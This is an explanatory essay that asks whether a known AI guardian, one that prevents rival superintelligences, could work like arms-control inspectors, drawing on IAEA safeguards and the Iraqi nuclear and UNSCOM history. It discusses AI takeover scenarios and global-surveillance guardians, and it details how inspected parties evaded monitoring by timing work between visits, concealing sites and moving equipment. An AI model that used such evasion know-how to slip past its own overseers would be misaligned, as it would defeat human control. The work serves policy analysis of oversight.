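# Declared Inspection Regimes as a Model for an Acknowledged AI Guardian

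## The open guardian and the idea of limited inspection

An acknowledged AI guardian is a hypothetical superintelligence, known to the public, whose task is to prevent the creation of rival superintelligences. A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than people at almost every kind of intellectual work. The guardian is meant to fill a gap in ordinary AI safety research, most of which aims to make one particular system safe. Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019) point out in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* that a safe system in one laboratory does nothing to stop a dangerous one in another. One remedy in their survey is to let the first superintelligence prevent all the others.

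A guardian needs a way to detect when someone starts a rival AI project, meaning an attempt to build an AI that could overpower or escape the guardian. It could use blanket watching, which is continuous monitoring of people, devices and places in general, with no prior suspicion and no agreed limits. Arms inspectors have worked differently since the 1960s. Governments report what they hold, inspectors check the reports at agreed places under agreed rules, and most of life in the inspected country goes unobserved. Little has been published on whether a guardian could work this way, so most claims about a guardian as inspector are inferences from the record of human inspectors.

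### The gatekeeper and the nanny

Max Tegmark, a physicist, described twelve possible futures with advanced AI in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*. In one of them, summarised by Conn (2017) in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, a "gatekeeper" AI aims to prevent anyone from building a second superintelligence while "interfering as little as necessary". Technological progress is permanently blocked as a result. Conn does not specify how the gatekeeper detects a rival, or whether people know that it exists. In another future, a "protector god" AI steers events but hides so well that many people doubt it exists. In a third, "1984", there is no guardian AI, and a human-run surveillance state bans certain AI research. An acknowledged guardian with limited inspection powers would prevent a second superintelligence, as the gatekeeper aims to, without the protector god's concealment or the surveillance of "1984".

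Six years earlier, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel had proposed a guardian with broader powers. *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011) imagined an AI about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes, connected to "powerful worldwide surveillance systems, online and in the physical world" and in control of a huge force of robots. Its built-in goals would include ending disease and scarcity, blocking any technology that threatened its other goals, avoiding rapid increases in its own intelligence, and ceding control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. Humanity would use the delay to work out how to build a much stronger AI safely. In a journal version, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), Goertzel also allowed for a nanny that permanently holds back the Singularity, the runaway growth of machine intelligence.

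The gatekeeper and the nanny have the same job where rivals are concerned, but they differ in how much they observe. The gatekeeper's goal limits its surveillance, at least if watching people counts as interfering with them. The nanny has no such limit, and Goertzel treats its surveillance largely as an engineering matter, replying to those who call it infeasible that the technology is advancing fast anyway. His design depends heavily on that surveillance. To explain how the nanny would recognise a technology smarter than itself in time to stop it, he compares it to a highly intelligent person supervising the projects of a room full of chimps. The comparison is persuasive because the supervisor is in the room. An inspector who visited on agreed days, and saw only the areas the chimps had listed, would have the same advantage in intelligence but much less information to work with.

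The main objection to the nanny concerns its goals. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, quoted in LessWrong's *Nanny AI*, argue that programming a safe nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of programming a fully benevolent superintelligence. If so, building the nanny first would not give people more time to solve them. Goertzel answers that the truly hard problem is keeping an AI's goals fixed while it rewrites itself into something vastly more intelligent, which the nanny would never do. But someone would still have to specify the right goals at the start, which Goertzel concedes is "a tough problem, without a perfect solution". Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, see promise in the idea but note that the nanny would need goals precise enough to stop other AIs without harming people, and that it is unclear how much easier those are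 to define than the goals of an unrestricted AI. Limited inspection might ease the difficulty, though this is an inference and not part of Goertzel's proposal. A duty to check reports against a written rule is narrower than a duty to prevent dangerous technology by whatever means, and so is presumably easier to specify. This would still leave open whether anyone could trust the guardian to keep to that duty.

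Goertzel grants that the scheme is odious, compares it with government, and challenges critics to produce "an alternative that's less odious and still at least moderately realistic". Bounded inspection is a candidate for that alternative.

### Why the guardian has to be open

Only a guardian that people know about can inspect in this way. A hidden one cannot ask a company to report its data centres, because the request would reveal it. It can enter a building secretly but cannot claim a right to enter, and it cannot publish any evidence it finds there and demand an explanation. Goertzel's nanny seems to be open by design, since it would listen to thoughtful people who believed that it had misread its own goals, and they would need to know it existed to advise it.

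*Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), lists three functions of verification: detecting violations, deterring them, and letting honest parties demonstrate their honesty. A hidden guardian can perform only the first. It cannot deter people who don't know it exists, and an innocent laboratory cannot demonstrate its innocence to a guardian whose existence it doubts. Secrecy also seems to push a guardian towards blanket surveillance, because a guardian that cannot ask for information has to find out everything for itself.

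Openness does give cheats some advantage. They can learn from published rules where not to build, and they can hide evidence before a scheduled visit. Inspectors respond with random selection and short notice, so that even cheats who know the rules have little warning of an inspection.

### How an inspection regime works

An inspection regime needs a rule that defines what is forbidden in terms an inspector can check. UNIDIR observes that a total ban is almost always easier to verify than a ceiling, because under a ban a single example proves a violation. This encouraged the negotiators of the 1987 US–Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles to agree on a total ban. A ban on rival superintelligences would also be total, but a half-built superintelligence does not show up in a photograph as a missile does. A guardian's rule would therefore probably have to apply to something countable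 that such a project needs, such as compute, the computing power that trains or runs an AI.

A party then submits a declaration listing the sites, materials or equipment it holds that fall under the rule. The first declaration sets a baseline, and later ones record changes. Entries typically give the location, number, characteristics and status of each kind of equipment.

Inspectors then make routine inspections, which are scheduled or random checks of declared sites. If a container has a tamper-proof seal, they don't need to watch it continuously. If every permitted item carries a unique tag, they don't need to count the whole stock, because any untagged item is a violation. Where a site holds secrets, the host can invoke managed access, which allows it to cover unrelated equipment or limit inspectors to certain rooms, as long as they can still check what they came to check. Under the 1987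 missile treaty, inspectors could X-ray a closed canister to identify the type of missile inside, at a resolution too low to reveal its design.

Routine inspections cover only declared sites. To find undeclared sites, where regulated activity goes unreported, inspectors compare the declaration with import records, technical journals, commercial satellite images and samples of dust or water. States also use their national technical means, which include satellites, sensors and signals intelligence, to check one another without entering anyone's territory. This is the closest a bounded regime comes to blanket surveillance, because satellites photograph sites whether or not anyone there is breaking the rules. The regime still limits what the images are for and what they permit. Inspectors can ask about a suspicious image, but they need a right of access before they can enter the site.

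If questions don't resolve a suspected violation, a party can demand a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to any site, declared or not. The demand amounts to an accusation, so treaties restrict it. Under a "green light" procedure, the inspection goes ahead only if a governing body votes for it. Under a "red light" procedure, it goes ahead unless the body votes to stop it. The founders of a guardian would have to make the same choice. A green light procedure would let humans block the guardian's inspections, but it would also let a rival's friends on the governing body protect that rival.

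The next step is to draw a finding from the evidence, separating an honest mistake from a deliberate breach and a trivial breach from a serious one. The last step is the response, which in arms control ranges from a private conversation to sanctions or military force under the UN Security Council. Human inspectors report what they find and governments decide how to respond, whereas Goertzel's nanny, with its robots, would do both.

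These regimes don't give inspectors access to everything at all times. UNIDIR remarks that "anytime anywhere" inspection is rarely achieved or even desirable, and gives the chemical industry as an example. Continuously monitoring every chemical plant in the world would verify a great deal but be enormously expensive, while declarations, data analysis and random inspections verify enough for much less. Bounded regimes do use some continuous monitoring, such as permanent teams at the gates of missile factories, but they limit it to named places and a stated purpose.

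### Correctness and completeness

Suppose a shopkeeper files a tax return that lists one bank account and the interest it earned. The tax office can check those figures with the bank. But the shopkeeper has left off a second account, held at another bank in a cousin's name, so the return is incomplete and misleading, even though every figure on it is correct. Checking the first account will not reveal the second. The office needs evidence from outside the return, perhaps a house too expensive for the declared income.

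A declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it includes everything the party should have declared. Ola Dahlman, a specialist in nuclear test ban verification, writes in UNIDIR's *Arms control verification* (2010) that correctness is fairly straightforward to verify but completeness is far more difficult.

If a site declares 1,000 machines and falsifies the entries for 50 of them, an inspector who examines 60 machines at random has about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false entry. This method works because the inspector has a list to sample from. Undeclared sites are not on any list, so an inspector who finds none cannot calculate a comparable probability that none exist.

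The best-known inspectorate, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), has to verify that a state's declaration of its nuclear material is both correct and complete. IAEA (2013) calls this "both the right and the obligation" of the agency. Richard Hooper, a former IAEA official writing for the IAEA (2003), recalls that inspectors tacitly assumed a state's first report was complete until the discovery of a secret Iraqi weapons programme in the early 1990s forced a change. Hooper adds that nobody can deal effectively with completeness without a high level of cooperation from the state under inspection. This is a problem because a state with something to hide has the least reason to cooperate.

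Even with wider access, inspectors still find it hard to establish that a state has declared all its nuclear material. In 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, 137 states had accepted both full safeguards and an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider information and access. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 of them, but for 61 it could conclude this only about the material they had declared. This does not imply that the 61 states were hiding material.

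### When one miss might be final

UNIDIR calls complete verifiability of arms control agreements both unachievable and unnecessary, since even a modest risk of exposure can deter a violator. The American negotiator Paul Nitze, whom Dahlman quotes, considered verification effective if it reveals a militarily significant violation early enough for the other side to respond and deny the violator any benefit. Detection and response together must therefore take less time than breakout, the time a violator needs to get from starting the violation to having the forbidden capability.

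Nitze's standard allows for small misses, because a state that hides a dozen missiles from an adversary with thousands gains little. An AI guardian might not recover from missing even one rival project, if that project built a superintelligence that could overpower it. Declared, bounded inspection may therefore have to stop every such project, and whether it can do so is an open question.

The best argument for limited inspection is that large-scale computing is hard to hide. Turchin and colleagues counted around 200 chip factories in the world in 2019, estimated that there were thousands of large data centres and similar installations, and thought that home computers without a network connection were probably too weak to support an advanced AI. If a rival still needs equipment on that scale, a guardian can track machines without monitoring people. Big projects also take time, which gives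 inspectors more chances to find them. If each month of illicit work carried an independent 10 per cent risk of discovery, inspectors would catch a two-year project 92 per cent of the time, and those odds would deter many would-be builders.

The same calculation also gives a reason to doubt the guardian. With a 10 per cent chance of detection each month, a three-month project escapes 73 times in 100, and nobody can promise that a rival will need two years. Turchin and colleagues warn that enough computers may already exist to create an advanced AI even if every chip factory closed. They expect that an AI agency modelled on the IAEA would need "much tighter and swifter control mechanisms", to the point of working as a world government for AI. Goertzel starts from the premise that advancing technology lets small groups do ever greater damage with ever fewer resources. If that holds for AI,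 the equipment that inspectors count will matter less each year. Even if inspectors catch each project with 95 per cent probability, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one of twenty independent attempts gets through.

All these percentages are illustrative, because nobody knows how small or how quick a rival project could be. There are records of how well inspectors find undeclared activity, and the longest comes from nuclear safeguards.

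## Nuclear safeguards and the Iraqi programme they missed

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear powers and commits every other member to forgo nuclear weapons. Each of those members must sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA, under which it declares all its nuclear material and lets inspectors check the declaration. The IAEA counted 182 such agreements in force in 2024. Iraq had one throughout the 1980s, and inspectors visited its main nuclear centre twice a year. Iraq still ran a secret enrichment programme for about nine years, partly at that centre.

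### How inspectors account for nuclear material

Safeguards rest on bookkeeping. A state divides its nuclear plants into accounting areas, records everything that enters or leaves each one, and reports the figures to the agency. At intervals, usually once a year, the plant's operator takes stock and closes the books with a simple sum:

*material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock*

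Suppose a fuel plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg and ships 60 kg. It should have 90 kg left. If the stocktaking finds 89.2 kg, 0.8 kg is unaccounted for. That need not mean theft, because plutonium sticks to the inside of pipes and no scale or detector is exact. Most plants therefore end the year with a small gap, and some with slightly more material than they should have.

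Inspectors compare the plant's records with the state's reports, count the containers, and weigh or measure some of them with their own instruments. Between visits they rely on seals and cameras. An intact seal on a cask lets them carry over the last measurement instead of repeating it, and a camera above a cooling pond shows whether anyone has lifted out spent fuel. The state also sends a description of each plant's design, and inspectors walk through the building to confirm that it matches and to identify where material could leave without passing a measuring point.

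In a routine inspection, inspectors may go only to agreed "strategic points", where nuclear material passes or is stored. This restraint is older than the NPT. The agency's rules of 1965–68, which the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints, required it to inspect no more than was needed for effective safeguards, to ask for as little design information as possible, and to protect commercial secrets. Those rules applied to particular plants and shipments. The comprehensive agreements of the 1970s extended inspection to all the nuclear material in a country but kept the restraint.

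The IAEA's safeguards system uses few inspections and cameras for the number of states and sites it covers. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) lists nearly 3,000 field checks in 191 states, nearly 1,400 cameras and more than 24,000 seals for 2025. That is about seven cameras per state. In 2024 the IAEA made just over 3,000 checks at more than 1,300 places, an average of little more than two visits per place.

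### How much material, and how soon

The formal objective of these agreements is the "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material". In 1977, an expert advisory group put numbers to that phrase, according to Cochran (2005) in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*.

A significant quantity is roughly the amount from which a state could make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. The agency sets it at 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, makes up 0.7 per cent of natural uranium. Uranium counts as highly enriched once that share reaches 20 per cent.

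To define "timely", the agency estimated how long a state would need to turn each kind of material into finished bomb components if everything else were ready. It then set a goal for how soon inspectors should notice a diversion, and the goal determines how often they visit.

| Material | Estimated time to make bomb components | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, unirradiated | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a compound | One month |
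| The same, inside irradiated reactor fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | One year |

Cochran thinks these numbers are too lenient. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group where he had worked on the question, estimated that even a country with low technical skill could build a 20-kiloton bomb from 6 kg of plutonium, and that a highly skilled one would need 3 kg. The group wanted the agency to cut its significant quantities by a factor of about eight. Cochran also calculates that Los Alamos made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less, so a state could finish a bomb well within the one-month goal. He adds that the agency inspects less often than its goals require, because it lacks money and member states resist.

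Faster detection would help less than one might expect. Cochran argues that if conversion takes ten days, there is not even time for the agency's staff to report to its board and the board to report to the UN Security Council. Safeguards on bomb-ready material therefore fail Nitze's test, which requires detection to leave time for a response.

### What a sample catches and what measurement hides

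If a store holds 200 cans, each containing 0.8 kg of plutonium, a state has to empty ten cans and pretend they are full to divert one significant quantity. How many cans must an inspector check?

If the inspector picks *n* of the *N* cans at random, any one falsified can escapes the sample with probability 1 − *n*/*N*. The chance that all *D* falsified cans escape is then about (1 − *n*/*N*) to the power *D*. Call the risk of failure that the inspector will accept β, set the two equal, and solve for *n*:

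*n* ≈ *N*(1 − β^(1/*D*))

For a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one empty can, β is 0.1. The tenth root of 0.1 is about 0.794, so *n* ≈ 200 × 0.206, and the inspector needs to check about 41 cans, or a fifth of the store.

The result depends heavily on how much the state has to falsify. If the significant quantity were cut by a factor of eight, to 1 kg, a state would need to empty only two cans, and the inspector would have to check 137. If a single can held enough for a bomb, the inspector would have to check 180 of the 200. The less a state needs to take, the closer the inspector comes to having to check everything. A guardian would have the same problem if a rival needed only a small part of a declared stock of chips.

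A state might also take 5 per cent of the material from every can. Inspectors would then need to sample only a handful of cans, but their instrument would have to detect a 5 per cent shortfall.

Precision matters most where the material is a liquid or a powder. A reprocessing plant dissolves spent reactor fuel and extracts the plutonium. A large commercial plant might process 800 tonnes of fuel a year, containing about 1 per cent plutonium, or 8,000 kg. Cochran estimates the accounting gap at such plants to be 0.5 to 1 per cent of the plutonium they process. At the upper figure, the yearly balance has a standard error of 80 kg.

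To keep false alarms to no more than 5 in every 100 years without diversion, inspectors have to ignore any gap smaller than 1.645 standard errors, or about 132 kg. A real loss has to be another 132 kg larger for the measured gap to exceed that threshold 95 times in 100. Inspectors can therefore reliably detect only losses above about 260 kg, enough for more than thirty bombs. Cochran more simply compares the usual gap with the significant quantity, and concludes that a state with a plant this size could divert a bomb's worth in about a month without detection.

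Operators can take stock more often. With the same 1 per cent error, a monthly balance would reliably detect a sudden loss of more than about 22 kg, which is still enough for nearly three bombs. It could miss a slow loss if an instrument always erred slightly in the same direction. Seals and cameras help to some degree, since they can show that nobody moved a cask even when the measurements are inconclusive. A guardian that counted chips would not have this measurement problem, because chips come in whole units.

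Both calculations start from a declared stock. Iraq's secret plants and their uranium were not part of one.

### The second programme at Tuwaitha

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969. Its declared nuclear work took place at Tuwaitha, a research centre south of Baghdad, where inspectors could see two research reactors, a store of fresh fuel and a small fuel-making laboratory. Richard Hooper recalls that the site had hundreds of buildings in *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's set of interviews with former inspectors. *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992) puts the inspected areas at little more than a quarter of the site. After Israel bombed the large new Osirak reactor at Tuwaitha in 1981, Iraq built earth banks over 30 metres high, which hid other parts of the site from view.

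The bombing also turned Iraq towards enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235. *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* (Albright, 1997) dates the formal decision to late 1981. Jaffar Dhia Jaffar, who ran the programme, later told inspectors that it could not have gone ahead without the attack.

Iraq's main method of enriching uranium was electromagnetic separation. A machine gives uranium atoms an electric charge and fires them through a strong magnetic field, where the lighter uranium-235 bends more sharply than uranium-238 and lands in a different collector. The United States had used the method for the Hiroshima bomb, then abandoned it for cheaper ones and declassified much of the technology. An Iraqi study recommended it in 1981, in large part because it suited a secret programme. The science was in open publications, the main equipment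 was not on export control lists, and Iraqi workshops could make the prototypes. However, the method was expensive and required a lot of labour.

From 1982 Iraqi engineers built several generations of these separators at Tuwaitha while inspectors continued to visit the reactors. The inspectors came each April and November, so Iraq could use the inspected buildings for other purposes in between. *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, a 1992 account by two of the inspectors, Davis and Kay, describes how Iraqi staff put uranium into a fuel bundle meant only for display and secretly used it in a safeguarded reactor to make about 3 grams of plutonium. They extracted another 3 grams from fuel that the agency had agreed to exempt from safeguards. The total was less than a thousandth of a significant quantity, which was too little for the agency's material accounting to detect but enough to practise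 the chemistry.

In 1987 Iraq hired a Yugoslav firm to build a full-scale enrichment plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, and it later used the same design for a second plant at Ash Sharqat. The main hall at Tarmiya had room for 70 separators. When allied aircraft bombed it in 1991, eight were running and 17 were being assembled. Davis and Kay estimate that at full performance the plant would have made 15 to 30 kg of weapon-grade uranium a year, enough for one or two bombs. By Iraq's account, it had produced only about 600 grams of uranium, enriched on average to only 4 per cent. Albright judges that it could not have yielded its first 15 kg of weapon-grade uranium before 1992.

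Davis and Kay estimate that the whole nuclear programme employed some 7,000 scientists and 20,000 other workers and cost perhaps $5–10 billion. Inspectors missed it despite its size, which weakens the argument that big projects are easy to detect. If enrichment work had carried an independent 10 per cent risk of discovery each month, its chance of staying hidden for nine years would have been about one in 90,000. The real risk was presumably far lower, probably because nobody was looking for this kind of plant.

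Iraq also had a plan that ordinary safeguards should have caught. In August 1990, after invading Kuwait, Iraq's leaders ordered staff to make a bomb within six months from the highly enriched reactor fuel that was under safeguards. Inspections were five to seven months apart, so Iraq could have done most of the work between two visits. The project fell behind, and the allied bombing in January 1991 stopped it. Inspectors learned how far the plan had gone only after Hussein Kamel, who had overseen Iraq's weapons programmes, defected in August 1995.

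### How the programme came to light

In April 1991, after the Gulf War, UN Security Council Resolution 687 required Iraq to declare all its weapons-usable nuclear material and related plants, and gave the IAEA much wider powers to check. Iraq first denied having any such material. Nine days later it admitted to some facilities and material that the agency had not known about.

The first team arrived in May. At Tuwaitha the inspectors found bombed buildings that someone had since stripped of equipment, wrecked further and strewn with rubble from elsewhere. They also visited Tarmiya, which Iraq described as a transformer factory, and noticed that its electricity supply was far too large for one. Thorne records that they located the declared fuel but left without settling whether Iraq had a secret programme.

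A defector described working as an engineer on a huge electromagnetic separation project. Reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha just after the inspectors had left. At the agency's headquarters in Vienna, a veteran of the American wartime programme sorted the team's photographs of Tarmiya into two piles. He said one pile showed the hall for enriching uranium to about 5 per cent and the other showed the hall for enriching it further. He recognised the layout from Oak Ridge, where the United States had enriched uranium during the war.

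The second team looked for the discs, which were magnet parts from the separators. On 23 June Iraqi officers refused to let it into a military site where the equipment was stored. When they let the team in three days later, the equipment was gone. On 28 June the inspectors arrived unannounced at another camp, near Fallujah. Guards stopped them at the gate but let some of them climb a water tower, from which they saw about a hundred trucks leaving by the back. Other inspectors raced round the camp and photographed the convoy while Iraqi security men fired at them. On 7 July, under pressure from the Security Council, Iraq declared its work on electromagnetic, centrifuge and chemical enrichment. It also disclosed nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported.

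Iraq continued to deny that it wanted a bomb until September, when inspectors acting on intelligence seized documents in Baghdad that described work on a weapon design.

The discovery depended on Iraq's defeat in war, a defector, foreign intelligence and an unannounced visit, none of which had been part of ordinary safeguards. The agency's laboratory skills also helped. Inspectors wiped surfaces at Tarmiya, and analysis of the particles revealed traces of nuclear material that a transformer factory would not leave.

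### What inspectors could not see and what nobody asked to see

Before 1991, much of the Iraqi programme was outside the agency's legal authority. Inspectors could routinely check declared material at agreed points, but had no routine right to enter the other buildings at Tuwaitha or to visit Tarmiya. Iraq did not have to report the equipment it bought or the separators it made. Even a new enrichment plant could go unreported for years, because states at the time usually submitted the design about 180 days before nuclear material was due to arrive. Iraq could therefore lawfully build most of Tarmiya without telling the agency. The agency's board closed that gap in 1992 by asking states to report a plant as soon as they decide to build it.

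The agency did have one stronger power. It could call a special inspection beyond the routine points if it thought a state's information was inadequate. Davis and Kay, writing in 1992, note that it had never done so. They also found no record of any NPT member asking for a special inspection in Iraq or offering evidence to justify one.

The agency also did not collect information it could have obtained without entering Iraq. Its directors had a policy of not working with intelligence services. In the PNNL interviews, a weapons expert who joined the Iraq team in 1994 says he believes that open publications in the late 1980s already gave clear signs of Iraqi interest in centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that most enrichment plants now use. Iraq was buying centrifuge parts wherever it could, and some governments had noticed. He thinks that if those governments had pressed the agency to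 demand answers, some evidence would have emerged before the war.

By his own account, it would have revealed only part of the programme. The centrifuge engineers bought equipment abroad, but those working on the electromagnetic programme made nearly everything in Iraq and put secrecy first. When they needed huge iron cores from Europe, Iraq's state electricity company ordered them as rough castings that would not arouse suspicion, and Iraqi workshops did the fine machining. Many specialists had also dismissed the electromagnetic method as obsolete. A special inspection needs a specific site, and during the war allied analysts still thought Tarmiya might be a centrifuge or missile plant. More curiosity might well have exposed the centrifuge purchases, but it would probably not have got inspectors into Tarmiya.

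The same expert objects to calling this the agency's failure. He argues that governments in general assumed a state that signed the NPT would keep its word, and designed the inspections accordingly. He spent years at the agency, so he has some interest in saying this, but the absence of any request from a member state supports him. Davis and Kay describe a serious failure of international safeguards, a criticism of the whole system that is broadly consistent with his account.

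### The Additional Protocol

In the autumn of 1991 Hans Blix, the head of the IAEA, asked the agency's advisory group on safeguards for recommendations. Hooper turned the results into a plan called Programme 93+2, named for its start in 1993 and its intended length of two years. The programme took longer than planned, and in May 1997 the board approved the Model Additional Protocol, which a state can choose to sign in addition to its comprehensive safeguards agreement.

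The protocol widens the declaration to cover every building on a state's nuclear sites, including those without nuclear material, as well as its uranium mines, its research on the fuel cycle and its plans for the next ten years. The state also has to report the manufacture and export of certain equipment, including electromagnetic separators. Under these rules Iraq would have had to account for the physics building at Tuwaitha or submit a false written declaration, which inspectors could then have checked.

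Inspectors may now visit any place on a declared nuclear site with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there for another inspection. They can also visit other locations, chiefly to resolve a question or an inconsistency, but normally only after the state has had a chance to explain. The state can use managed access to protect its secrets. The expert in the PNNL interviews worries when newspapers describe this as access "anytime, anywhere". He regards the powers that inspectors had in Iraq after 1991 as "dream conditions" that no freely negotiated treaty would grant.

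Environmental sampling, which had helped to expose Tarmiya, became a regular tool. Enrichment plants almost always leak microscopic particles, and a laboratory can measure the uranium's enrichment level from a single wipe. Marvin Miller, a specialist whom Cochran quotes at length, considers sampling a strong deterrent to making weapon-grade uranium in a declared plant. Sampling does not show whether a plant is making more low-enriched uranium than it reports. A hidden plant could use that surplus as feed and so need far fewer machines.

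Hidden enrichment plants have also become much smaller. Miller estimates that a centrifuge plant able to make 25 kg of 90 per cent enriched uranium a year would occupy about 500 square metres and use less than 100 kilowatts. Iraq's plant at Tarmiya was meant to produce a similar amount in a main hall of 9,600 square metres, with a 175-megawatt substation on the site. A centrifuge plant therefore needs about a twentieth of the floor space and less than a thousandth of the power for the same output. It also leaks so little that sampling the air and soil of a whole region would be unlikely to find it. The agency acquired tools that would have exposed the Iraqi programme of the 1980s, but hidden plants became harder to detect over the same period.

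Much therefore depends on the last element of the reform, in which the agency assesses the state as a whole instead of each plant separately. Analysts compare the state's declaration with inspection results and outside evidence, which now includes information from governments, and look for inconsistencies. A country that imported special steel for centrifuge rotors but declared no centrifuges, for example, would have to explain the discrepancy. Investigators eventually pieced the Iraqi programme together in a similar way after a war, but the new method is meant to work without one.

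### What the agency can conclude now

If this assessment finds no sign of undeclared material or activity, and the declared material is in order, the agency concludes that all nuclear material in the country remains in peaceful use. It calls this the broader conclusion. According to an EU statement to the agency's board (EU, 2026), the agency reached the broader conclusion for 75 states for 2025, the same number as in 2024. It was still evaluating whether anything was undeclared in another 63 states with both agreements in force. Those 138 states became 140 in 2026, when Guinea and Somalia joined them. The IAEA sometimes cites a higher total, 144 in mid-2025, because it also counts six states that have the protocol but no comprehensive agreement, including the recognised nuclear powers.

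Nearly three decades after the board approved the protocol, the agency draws its strongest conclusion for about two in five of the states with comprehensive agreements. A state can lose this conclusion through no fault of its own. Ukraine has lost it because the war keeps inspectors from verifying some of the material it had declared.

States without the protocol are still in roughly the same position as Iraq in the 1980s. In 2024, the IAEA could conclude only that the declared material was in peaceful use for 31 of them. It drew no conclusion for another 15, which have little or no nuclear material and still use a simplified agreement from 1974. The board recognised that agreement as a weakness in 2005. The simplified terms depend on the state having little to declare, but they make it hard for the agency to check whether it does.

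Even the broader conclusion is a judgement with no probability attached, since hidden plants are on no list that inspectors could sample.

Governments are still negotiating agreements that give inspectors no new right to enter undeclared sites. *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps*, a Reuters report published by the Jerusalem Post in November 2026, describes the inspection terms of a planned nuclear deal between the United States and Saudi Arabia. Saudi Arabia has not signed the Additional Protocol, but inspectors could visit any place on a declared site at the same short notice as under the protocol, and Saudi Arabia would confine enrichment to declared sites. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, called the terms "very satisfactory". In Iraq, the same terms would have let inspectors into every building at Tuwaitha, which was declared, but would have given them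 no new right to enter Tarmiya, which was not.

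## Iraq from 1991 to 2003: inspection almost without limits

The nuclear inspectors who uncovered Iraq's enrichment programme in 1991 worked alongside a Special Commission, UNSCOM, which the UN Security Council had created to enforce the ceasefire terms in Resolution 687. Those terms also required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and every ballistic missile with a range above 150 kilometres. UNSCOM worked in Iraq until December 1998, and its powers came closer to a guardian's than those of any earlier inspectorate. Unlike the safeguards inspectors of the 1980s, it could visit any site in the country.

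### UNSCOM's powers

Iraq had to declare its weapons, and UNSCOM would check the declaration and supervise the destruction of everything forbidden. An exchange of letters in May 1991 settled the details. Tucker (1996), in *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment*, lists the rights it gave inspectors. They could enter any site, declared or not, without notice, and Iraq had no right to refuse them or insist on managed access. They could demand and keep documents, question staff, take samples, install remote-controlled cameras and fly over the country. Iraq at first rejected these terms as an infringement of its sovereignty, and signed only under heavy pressure from the Security Council, including an implicit threat of renewed war. The Council also gave Iraq a continuing incentive to comply by promising to lift the oil embargo once it had disarmed.

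UNSCOM could order Iraq to destroy equipment as well as weapons. The United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995), which contains UNSCOM's report for that autumn, describes one such order. In April 1995 UNSCOM told Iraq to destroy five pieces of equipment bought for a banned missile engine. UNSCOM's cameras then recorded Iraqi staff still using the equipment. UNSCOM reported this to the Security Council, and Iraq destroyed the equipment by the end of July.

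According to the same report, UNSCOM was by then monitoring 79 biological sites, including 35 research and university sites and 13 breweries, distilleries and dairies, because equipment that ferments beer can also grow bacteria. It had tagged more than 120 pieces of missile equipment. Three times a year it picked a tenth of Iraq's permitted missiles and checked that nobody had extended their range. All this cost about $20 million a year, not counting the staff, aircraft and equipment that governments lent.

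This was still not blanket watching. UNSCOM could go anywhere, but its cameras pointed at particular machines in particular buildings.

In practice, UNSCOM's right to go anywhere depended on the Security Council's willingness to enforce it. Scott Ritter, an American inspector, told PBS about a standoff at the agriculture ministry in Baghdad, where UNSCOM wanted to search an archive. Crowds pelted the inspectors' cars with rotten vegetables, and a man tried to stab one of them through a window. The Council did nothing and the team withdrew. When another team got in weeks later, the archive was gone. In February 1998 Iraq also won special rules for its presidential sites. Arms Control Today's *Iraq Strikes New Deal On Inspections at Special Sites* reports that senior diplomats had to take part in each inspection there.

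### The animal feed factory at Al Hakam

Inspectors had no trouble getting into Al Hakam, a factory in the desert south-west of Baghdad, but they struggled to prove what it was for. Iraq said the plant made single-cell protein, an animal feed produced by growing microbes in tanks. The same tanks can grow anthrax, so their presence did not prove either use. CBW Events, a chronology of chemical and biological weapons, records that one inspection team concluded in 1994 that Al Hakam could not produce biological weapons. The team's report infuriated some of UNSCOM's other experts.

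In its April 1995 report, UNSCOM published its reasons for suspecting the Al Hakam plant (United Nations, 1995). The building Iraq declared as an animal house had an expensive air filtration system of the kind used to contain infectious agents. When UNSCOM asked for the ventilation plan of another building, Iraq replied that it had lost that page. No foreign contractor had visited the site, and Iraq had given a false destination for a fermenter it bought for the plant. Tucker notes that the dryer on Al Hakam's bacterial pesticide line could produce particles too fine to settle on crops but the right size to reach deep into the lungs.

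Iraq had answers to most of these points, though often strained ones, but it had more trouble explaining its purchase of growth medium, the nutrient used to grow bacteria in laboratories. In 1988 an Iraqi import agency bought nearly 39 tonnes of it. Iraq said that the medium was for hospitals, which use it to diagnose infections, and that the size of the order was a mistake. By Iraq's own figures, its hospitals used less than 200 kg a year, so the order would have lasted them almost two centuries. The manufacturer guaranteed the medium for only four or five years. It arrived in drums of 25 to 100 kg, although medium spoils soon after opening and hospitals normally get it in packages of a kilogram or less. The order included few of the types that hospitals use, and the types it did include were suitable for growing anthrax and botulinum bacteria.

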